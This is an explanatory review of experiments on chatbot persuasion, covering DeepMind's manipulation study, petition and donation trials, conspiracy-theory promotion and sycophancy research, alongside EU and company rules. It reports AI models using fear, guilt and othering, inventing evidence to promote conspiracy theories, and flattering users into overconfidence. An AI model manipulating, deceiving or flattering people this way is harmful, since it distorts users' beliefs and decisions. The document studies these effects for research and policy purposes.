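After the final rating, DeepMind told participants in the policy studies that local civic organisations were partners in the research. Participants could sign an anonymous petition, and those who agreed to sign could add a short statement if they felt strongly enough about the policy. They could also donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit that campaigned on the issue. DeepMind had invented the organisations, and participants could not leave the browser window to look them up. At the end, DeepMind told them that the organisations were not real.

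Both requests matched the participant's final belief. Participants who finished in favour of ending federal funding for public broadcasters saw a petition to end it, while those who finished against saw one to keep it. If Gemini argued for ending the funding and didn't persuade a participant at all, that participant could sign the petition to keep it and still count as having acted. In a summary of their measures, Akbulut and colleagues describe the petition as aligned with the model's goal, which does not fit their account of the task.

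If the task worked as that account describes, it is more useful as a measure of mobilisation, meaning whether people will act on whatever view they hold at the end, and is a poor measure of whether they did what the model wanted. About 40% agreed to sign after explicit steering and 39% after non-explicit steering, compared with 34% after reading the cards. Donations rose from 12% to about 15%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

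The extra signatures could have come from people who had just changed sides, people whose existing view had strengthened, or people whose ratings hadn't changed. The published counts combine these groups. Separating them would show whether agreement from a chatbot makes people more willing to act when their opinion stays the same.

Differences between countries suggest that belief and action do not always change together. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants but were more likely to agree to an action or commit money. But these comparisons include the people who read cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country respond to such requests more than any effect of AI.

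### Manipulative techniques and their effects

To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight techniques, which they call manipulative cues:

| Cue | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting |
| Othering and maligning | Divides people into an in-group and an out-group, and attributes bad qualities or unfair blame to the out-group |
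| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in the people and institutions around someone, such as the news media |
| Doubt in perception | Makes someone question their own judgement or memory |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow a group's norms |
| False urgency or scarcity | Rushes a decision by claiming that time or supply is short |

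Another language model checked every reply in the policy studies for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so Gemini sometimes manipulated people when it had only a goal and no instructions to manipulate. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt.

These rates depend on the checking model, which was reliable only in clear cases. It was right on about 95% of a set of clear examples labelled by experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the checker had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed slightly more with the checker than with ordinary raters, but only weakly with either.

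Othering and maligning is the cue closest to identity affirmation. When the steelworker's chatbot told him that politicians had sold out people like him, it divided people into his group and those who had wronged it. The checker might count this as othering if the blame was unfair, but it would probably find no cue in the statement that his anger was justified. The list of cues also omits praise and flattery, although DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative chatbot behaviour that Akbulut and colleagues discuss, includes sycophancy.

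Othering and making someone doubt their environment were positively correlated with belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were negatively correlated with changes in both belief and behaviour. This is weak evidence that turning people against an out-group persuades them or that frightening them backfires, because the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, of which one or two would look significant by chance, although the researchers tested fewer because they left out the rarest cues. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

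A larger problem is that the cues were not randomly assigned, because Gemini chose what to write in response to each person. It may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the cues did not cause the resistance. Similarly, a participant who complained about politicians may have prompted Gemini to use othering, and may already have been easy to persuade.

The comparison between the two steering conditions is better evidence, because the researchers did assign those at random. Explicit steering more than tripled the share of policy replies that contained a cue. Yet the share of people whose beliefs strengthened was only about 1 percentage point higher than with non-explicit steering, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The share whose beliefs flipped differed by about 3 points, which was not significant either. On policy, then, adding a mixture of manipulative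 cues to a one-sided argument changed people's ratings little, which fits the earlier finding that persuasion works mainly through facts. In finance and health, however, explicit steering strengthened more people's beliefs than non-explicit steering did, and in health it also flipped more.

### Agreement mixed with argument

DeepMind's test partly addresses the objection that persuasion experiments overlook affirmation. The researchers separately reported results for the 1,344 people who talked with Gemini about policy and started on the side it argued for or at exactly 50.

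But Gemini was still arguing for an assigned position. The researchers had set its goal without regard to participants' views, so it was on the side of many of them by chance. Its task was to give supporters of facial recognition more reasons to support it, whether or not it also told them that their fears about crime were justified. As in the levers study, the chatbot gave people reasons along with agreement, and comparing Gemini with one-sided cards does not separate the effects of the two. To separate them, researchers would need a chatbot that took people's side without giving them new arguments.

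The researchers also didn't ask how certain participants were, how attached they felt to a group or whether they had a grievance. The final surveys covered the chatbot's qualities and participants' skill with AI and attitudes towards it, with extra questions on money and health. The invitation to write a statement came closest to measuring attitude strength, because it was for signers who felt strongly about the policy, but it isn't one of the four outcomes that Akbulut and colleagues report. If the steelworker had taken part and stayed at 90, the study could have recorded his signature but not whether he had become more bitter or certain.

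Some of these gaps exist for ethical reasons. The researchers could not justify causing real harm, so they used invented funds and supplements and kept the stakes low. King writes that DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible. Akbulut and colleagues also list companionship, romance and mental health as settings for later work. In those settings people would talk about their own lives, which would give a chatbot far more opportunity to affirm them than a conversation about railways or farm subsidies.

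### European rules on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they also meet certain conditions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises these from the European Commission's guidelines. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else.

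Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* explains that the same requirements of distorted behaviour and likely significant harm apply. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission published its non-binding guidelines the same month.

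The Act therefore targets behaviour and harm. A change of belief matters only if it leads to a decision. If the steelworker finishes his conversation at 90 and angrier than before, but acts no differently than he would have anyway, his chatbot has not broken Article 5. If he has lost his job, a chatbot that exploited his situation might come under Article 5(1)(b), but only if it distorted his behaviour and significant harm was likely.

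The ban is in one respect broader than many definitions of persuasion, because the guidelines do not require any human to have intended to deceive. An effect on behaviour can be enough, so a company could not defend a manipulative assistant simply by showing that nobody had meant it to manipulate.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more influence on what developers test. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; cyberattacks; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, they must develop scenarios of how it could arise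 in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

Akbulut and colleagues interpret both the Code and the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. They argue that tests before release should also cover attempts to manipulate. At that stage, a developer can observe a model's replies but can only estimate the harm they might cause. Effects too small to significantly harm any one person may also add up to a large effect on society.

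### Thresholds at Google and OpenAI

Google introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the latest version is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and additional harm at a severe scale could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and gives no figure for a substantial change, so no odds ratio alone can show whether a model has reached it. DeepMind's test counts strengthening a belief as changing it, which suggests that reinforcement could contribute to reaching the level, although a rise in certainty that changed neither ratings nor actions would not.

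OpenAI also once had a threshold for persuasion, one of four categories tracked by its original Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The highest level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. That threshold was closer to mobilising people than to changing their opinions.

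OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now tracks a risk only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

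Mowshowitz objected strongly to the removal because persuasion was also no longer on the list of risks that OpenAI only researches. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) found the removal reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and harder to define than a risk such as help with a biological weapon. DeepMind's study partly supports both sides. It shows that a company can test for manipulation, and King writes that Google bases its model testing on the same evaluations. But the study took thousands of participants, and the results for one subject or country did not predict those for another.

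Harmful manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU Code and a California law, defines it as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Unlike for the other three risks it covers, the framework doesn't define severity levels for harmful manipulation. OpenAI considers monitoring models after release a better response than testing them beforehand.

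Monitoring could detect a campaign like the Internet Research Agency's, whose fake accounts would be evidence of an influence operation even if nobody's opinion had changed. It is less suited to an ordinary assistant that agrees with the steelworker every evening, because nobody is running a campaign. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should act, covers that kind of behaviour. The latest revision includes changes on sycophancy, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November. The Preparedness Framework may change as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its models came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

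## Experiments on petitions, donations and sharing

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to win signatures for real petitions. DeepMind's petitions were invented, and a signature on one did not show that the model had succeeded. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part more than once, which produced 17,950 sets of answers.

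### Real signatures

Each experiment used eight petitions by British campaign groups, and a computer assigned every participant to one of them. The six petitions used in both experiments called for proportional representation, better treatment of mother pigs, limits on facial recognition, the right to work for asylum seekers, protection for trees and action on child poverty. The other four concerned nuclear war, banks that finance fossil fuels, care for disabled children and economic inequality.

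Participants first rated their support for the petition and for its sponsor from 1 to 7. About four-fifths then talked with a model, such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

Everyone, including the control group, then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted only people who entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form. Talking with the persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 responses, September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 responses, March 2026).

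The first experiment also tested whether people would give money or effort. Participants in the treatment group donated about 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They also clicked a button slightly more often to earn money for the petition's sponsor, but this effect depended on the child poverty petition. When they could switch the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the sponsor.

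Signing a petition with a real name and email address is harder to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers than moving a slider a few points. But signing still takes little effort, and the participants were being paid for their attention. The causes were also fairly uncontroversial. None of the petitions asked for a tariff or tighter immigration controls, and few would have divided neighbours as the Houston rallies did.

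### Information and signatures

If changed opinions led people to sign petitions, the chatbots that changed opinions most should have collected the most signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this prediction in three steps.

The researchers began by comparing the first experiment's 15 conditions, which combined five models with three types of conversation. For each condition, they estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

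In the first experiment, the conditions in which participants reported learning more also tended to change support more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. In the second experiment, these correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

Finally, the researchers compared the instructions they had randomly assigned to the models. In the first experiment, telling a model to give people facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn from a pool of 200 other prompts. But petition signing rose by similar amounts, 12 percentage points with the facts instruction and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points compared with an average of about 20 for the other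 strategies.

The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ conditions is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which for the eight strategies runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. The 15 conditions of the first experiment give a range from −0.47 to 0.55. A moderate relationship could easily be hiding in either. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which leaves little variation for attitudes to explain. The results on learning are firmer, because in the first experiment the intervals around 0.87 and −0.15 do not overlap.

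Conversations that used facts did produce signatures. A rise of 16.2 points is large, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues note that their effects match or exceed those of many experiments with face-to-face canvassing or direct messages. But a chatbot that gave people more facts did not get more signatures than one that took another approach. Perhaps all the persuasive conversations worked simply because they kept people thinking about a petition for several minutes and asked them to sign it, while the control group talked about recycling. No condition had a chatbot discuss the petition without pushing it, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of being reminded about the petition.

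### Supporters who had not yet signed

People who already agreed with a petition could have signed it without changing their minds, so the researchers separated supporters, who had rated their support at 6 or 7 before the conversation, from everyone else. The effects on behaviour were concentrated among supporters, while the effects on attitudes were concentrated among the other participants. A further check suggested that the smaller effect on supporters' attitudes was not simply due to their ratings having no room to rise.

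A chatbot's effect on attitudes can differ from its effect on signatures. Suppose one chatbot uses a stream of facts to move a sceptic from 2 to 4 on a scale of support for a petition. That is a big change of opinion, but someone at 4 has no particular reason to sign. Another chatbot talks with a supporter who stays at 7, and persuades her to sign now rather than later. The first chatbot would score far higher on a test of opinion change, but a campaign that needed signatures would prefer the second.

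Much of the rise in signing therefore seems to come from mobilising supporters. This is the best experimental evidence so far that a chatbot can influence people who already agree with it while hardly changing their opinions. However, the comparison between supporters and others was exploratory, as the researchers had not committed to it before they saw the data. It also shows who responded but not why. An appeal to sign may work on supporters because it affirms them, or because they are the only people who want to sign.

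### The appeal to identity

The second experiment gave each of eight strategies to about 1,000 people, and one of the eight was an appeal to identity.

| Strategy | What the model did | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Led people from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
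| Emotional activation | Stirred empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Described people to themselves as someone who turns values into action | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Had people imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Showed how individual actions lead to measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
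| Information on the issue | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The ranges come from those four strategies ranking between commitment escalation and information on the issue. They must have averaged about 19 points, because the overall average was 19.7. With groups of this size, a gap of 3 or 4 points between two strategies could be due to chance.

Identity labelling worked, but no better than helping people make a plan, and probably a little worse. The instruction seems to have had its intended effect. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had felt the process behind each strategy, and the strategies generally produced the intended feelings.

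Telling someone she is the kind of person who acts on her values is a mild form of identity affirmation. It confirms a flattering self-image so that signing feels consistent with that image, but it does not confirm that she belongs to a group or has been wronged. None of the eight strategies stressed belonging. Emotional activation came closest to confirming a grievance, but most of the petitions concerned injustice to others, such as children, refugees or pigs.

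### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders on policy opinions in their first three studies and on real donations in their fourth. For the fourth, they recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the same fundraising firm as before, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The set-up was otherwise much like that of the earlier studies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the AI. All participants, including the control group, could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

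In the revised version of November 2026, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. In the June version, the increases were 17.2p and 6.4p. The exact size of the AI's lead is therefore uncertain, but in both versions it raised donations by much more than the canvassers, who were professionals working on a cause they knew.

The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, because this kind of information had done reasonably well in the petition study. That result suggests that facts can move people to act, and that facts about what their action will accomplish may do more than facts about how bad the problem is. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven processes from the petition study, including identity labelling, though the AI had instructions to use only one of them.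 The biggest differences were in planning, commitment and information on impact. Participants gave these ratings after the decision to donate or the conversation that led to it, and those who liked the AI may have given it high marks for everything.

The analysis adjusted for people's earlier feelings about Save the Children and their earlier willingness to donate. This makes the estimate more precise, but it does not show whether the extra money came from existing sympathisers or from people the AI had won over.

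In September 2026, typically four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The charity still keeps the first donation, and a petition keeps its signatures, so fading is less of a reason to discount persuasion here than it is for opinions.

### Conspiracy theories and social media posts

In the petition study, participants acted without much change in their opinions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found roughly the reverse when they asked Americans to write social media posts about conspiracy theories.

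In four experiments, 3,996 participants each named a theory they were unsure about and rated the chance that it was true. The researchers kept only ratings between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it debunked one. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6. When trying to promote a theory under this rule, the model sometimes ended up arguing against it, and otherwise had to mislead with true facts taken out of context.

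Participants found the promoting AI more collaborative than the debunking one. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting AI affirmed their judgement while the debunking AI challenged them. The researchers did not test this explanation. The promoting AI also gave people more information that was new to them, which could have made it more pleasant to talk to.

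At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI promoting the belief might have used false information, and another AI rebutted its claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is one of the few direct tests of whether people resist counter-arguments after an agreeable conversation, and it found no sign that they do. But the correction came within minutes, and most sources of affirmation never admit to using false information.

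The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, added the posts. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a post about their theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it publicly. Five language models scored each post's stance from 0, against the theory, to 100, for it. The researchers then combined stance $s$ and likelihood of sharing $\ell$ into one number:

$$w = (s - 50)\times\frac{\ell}{100}.$$

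A post that strongly supports a theory, at 90, but that its writer has a 10% chance of sharing scores only 4. A milder post, at 70, scores 16 if the chance of sharing it is 80%. For a simpler measure, the researchers counted the people who were more likely than not to share a post supporting the theory. The models that had instructions to promote theories produced these changes:

| Model | Belief in the theory (points) | People who would share a supporting post (percentage points) |
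|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it mostly argued against the theories, contrary to its instructions. None of the three increases in sharing was statistically significant, but each estimate is based on only about 160 people and two came close to significance, so promotion may well have had a modest effect. Debunking had a much larger effect. Across the four models, it reduced the share of people who would share a supporting post by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would share an opposing post by 22.2 points.

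Costello and colleagues think people are careful about what they say in public because passing on a false story can damage their reputation. Someone may leave the conversation with the chatbot fairly convinced that the moon landing was a hoax and still not want to tell his friends. These participants all started out unsure, which probably made them more cautious than committed believers, whose friends may already believe the theory. For ethical reasons, the researchers also asked only for mock posts. When participants rated how likely they were to share, they were predicting their own behavior, which is much weaker evidence of action than a signature or a donation.

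### Opinion as a stand-in for action

Unlike the petition study, the conspiracy experiment also compared changes in opinion and intended action within the same person. People whose beliefs changed more also tended to change their posts more, with a correlation of 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations in the petition study, because those compared whole conditions. A strategy that changes more minds does not necessarily win more signatures, even if people who change their minds are somewhat more likely to sign.

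Researchers can learn something about people's actions from their opinions, but not enough to replace measuring the actions. Measuring only opinion can understate influence, as when supporters sign a petition they already agreed with, or overstate it, as when people become surer of a conspiracy theory but keep it to themselves. Costello and colleagues also found that debunking shifted what people would post more than promotion did, even among participants whose belief had not moved towards the AI's position. An opinion-shift test would have recorded no persuasion of these participants, yet some of them had become warier of repeating the theory.

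That is a real effect on people whose opinions did not change, and it came from contradicting them. If anything, it is a reason not to assume that affirmation causes whatever effects opinion-shift tests miss. The signatures and donations don't show what affirmation does either, because the chatbots that obtained them asked for them and gave people reasons or plans. A chatbot that tells the steelworker his anger is justified, and never mentions a petition, might make him quicker to sign the next one he sees, or it might equally leave him feeling heard and less inclined to do anything.

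## Chatbots that agree with a user's opinions

Researchers set the goals of the chatbots that won signatures and donations. An ordinary assistant has no petition to promote, and the usual worry is that it will tell people they are right. Experiments on such agreement seem to contradict each other. In some, agreeable chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme. In another, an ordinary chatbot favoured people's first inclinations, but their decisions became less extreme.

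### Political opinions after an agreeable conversation

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers divided them among four versions of the chatbot:

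| Version | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Validated and affirmed the person's view |
| Disagreeable | Questioned the person's view and raised other perspectives |
| Unprompted | Discussed gun control without special instructions |
| Control | Talked about owning cats and dogs |

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics. Across the experiments, chatbots that agreed with people made them more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect.

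These effects are small compared with the 9 or 10 points that chatbots typically move opinions when they argue for a policy. But an ordinary opinion-shift test could have missed them, because the sycophantic chatbot moved supporters of gun control up the scale and opponents down it. A test without a question about certainty would also have missed the effect on certainty, which may be the larger one.

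GPT-4o with no added instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. People who discussed gun control with it ended up about as extreme as those who had talked about pets. The harmful effects came from a chatbot instructed to take people's side.

After talking with a sycophantic chatbot, people were also more likely to rate themselves above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is close to identity affirmation, since it concerns what people think of themselves rather than gun control. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that many people do not dismiss a chatbot's approval as flattery.

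### Agreement with and without facts

In the studies of policy opinions by Google DeepMind and others, chatbots that took a person's side also gave that person arguments. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked with GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the sycophantic chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others validated people without giving any. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots the same way.

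When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme views after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them than after talking to one that disagreed. Iyer reports that when the chatbots gave no facts, agreement and disagreement did not differ in their effect on extremity. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts caused the changes in both extremity and certainty, and that validation made the conversations enjoyable.

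This is the most direct evidence so far on the steelworker's chatbot, which told him that his anger was justified and offered no figures. It suggests that such a conversation would leave his rating and his certainty roughly unchanged. But the study compared agreement with disagreement, so some of the difference in the conversations with facts may have come from unwelcome facts making people more moderate. If participants were split equally among the control group and the four kinds of chatbot, each group had about 240 people. A simple comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. Validating someone's view on immigration is also milder than telling him that politicians betrayed people like him.

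Enjoyment could still matter outside the laboratory. Participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. If people return to a chatbot because it validates them, they may hear more one-sided facts over time, although none of the three experiments tested this.

### Thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether agreement affects people's choices. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans, each of whom faced 10 of 30 decision problems assembled by an earlier research team. In one, people had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger. Others involved investing money, estimating a tax bill and choosing how many paid counting jobs to take on. In another, people said how strongly they would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation. In most tasks, real money depended on the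 choice.

After reading about a problem, people said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. A computer then assigned them to no conversation, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, after which they made their final decision. Conversations lasted about three minutes and by default began with a message that stated the person's leaning. Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and brief, and the more sycophantic one also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

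To measure sycophancy, the researchers had another language model check which of about 200 possible considerations came up in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points. Supporting considerations made up 62% of those the ordinary chatbot raised and 77% of those the more sycophantic one raised.

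The ordinary chatbot was free to raise objections. When one person said they were leaning towards taking on more counting jobs, it replied that this could increase their earnings, but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected.

### Measuring the gap between two leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the gap between the average choice of people who first leaned up and that of people who first leaned down. To find out how a chatbot changes this gap, they estimate

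$$\text{Choice}_i = \alpha + \beta_0 U_i + \beta_1 T_i U_i + \beta_2 T_i D_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $U_i$ is 1 if person $i$ leaned up and $D_i$ is 1 if they leaned down, while $T_i$ is 1 if they talked with the chatbot. So $\beta_1$ is the chatbot's effect on people who leaned up, and $\beta_2$ is its effect on people who leaned down. The change in polarisation is $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. In standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot, the results were:

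| Chatbot | Effect on people leaning up | Effect on people leaning down | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot moved both groups towards the middle. It closed about a fifth of the gap between them, which was 1.03 standard deviations without a conversation.

A signed mean, which simply averages everyone's movement up or down the scale, would have shown almost none of this. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect of the ordinary chatbot would be

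$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.113) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.103) = -0.005 .$$

The gap also shows when the two groups move apart. In the earlier example of a chatbot that agrees with both sides about a tariff, $\beta_1$ is 8 and $\beta_2$ is −8, so the gap grows by 16 points although the signed mean is zero. Unlike distance from neutral, the gap also handles people who change sides. Someone who first leaned against the tariff and ends up supporting it still counts in the group that originally leaned against it, so the gap narrows.

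The gap does not change if a chatbot moves everyone equally in one direction, so researchers also need the signed mean. It also stays the same when people become more certain without changing their choices.

### Less polarised choices and more certainty

The ordinary chatbot had an estimated depolarising effect in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these effects were at least marginally significant. The only comparable sign of polarisation was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

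Few researchers had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, of whom 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise people's choices.

The more sycophantic chatbot did not polarise choices compared with no conversation. The 95% interval around its estimate runs from about −0.10 to 0.04 standard deviations, so any average polarising effect is probably small. But the added sycophancy did affect people, because it removed most of the ordinary chatbot's depolarising effect.

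The estimate of 0.22 standard deviations may be somewhat too high. Three tasks offered only two options, and anything that makes people choose more haphazardly there brings the averages closer together. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell to 0.13. But haphazard choices cannot explain the whole result, because people's errors on tasks with a correct answer also shrank, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards a choice has probably thought less about the reasons against it, so an opposing consideration may affect them more than another supporting one.

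People also became more certain that their final choice was right for them. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. A study that measured only choices would have found almost no effect from the more sycophantic chatbot and missed the increase in certainty. This supports the complaint that tests of opinion change overlook attitude strength, but people were rating their certainty about their final choice, which was not always the one they had first leaned towards.

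### How confirming examples raise confidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how a chatbot could make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. In their explanation, this can happen when the chatbot selects examples to fit what a person already believes and the person takes them for a fair sample, even if the person is unbiased and the chatbot says nothing false.

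Suppose that if steel tariffs work, mills survive in 80% of the towns affected, and if they fail, mills survive in only 20%. In fact they fail. The steelworker thinks there is a 60% chance that they work, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and tells his chatbot so. It picks out real towns to match his view, so four of the five it describes still have a mill. Each surviving mill multiplies his odds by 4, and each closed one divides them by 4. His odds become

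$$1.5 \times \frac{4^4}{4} = 96 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 99%. Someone else who started with the same evidence might tell the chatbot that tariffs fail. She hears about one surviving mill and four closed ones, and her belief that tariffs work falls to about 2%. She is right, but only because her guess happened to be right, and the chatbot would have made her just as certain of the opposite.

If six in ten people with this evidence name the first view and four in ten the second, their average belief after the conversations is still about 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. Let $d_0$ be the evidence a person starts with, $h^*$ the hypothesis they give the chatbot, and $d_1$ the example it returns. If people name hypotheses in proportion to how probable they find them, and the chatbot draws examples as though each person's hypothesis were true, then

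$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

On average, the examples are exactly what people already expect, so people learn nothing from them. Yet anyone who keeps receiving examples chosen to fit the same hypothesis grows more confident in it. A chatbot that ignored the hypothesis and drew its examples from the real world would gradually lead people to the truth, provided they had considered it as a possibility. An opinion-shift test can therefore show a reassuringly unchanged average even when many individuals have become nearly certain. Another recent model gives a similar result for delusional spirals, in which a chatbot reinforces a false belief over many exchanges.

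Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but here the rule was simply that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and saw new numbers from GPT-5.1. All the sequences were supposed to fit the true rule, and the researchers varied how the chatbot chose them:

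| How the chatbot chose numbers | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version praised people enthusiastically but had no instructions about the numbers. With that version, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not make people less likely to find it than they were with the ordinary chatbot.

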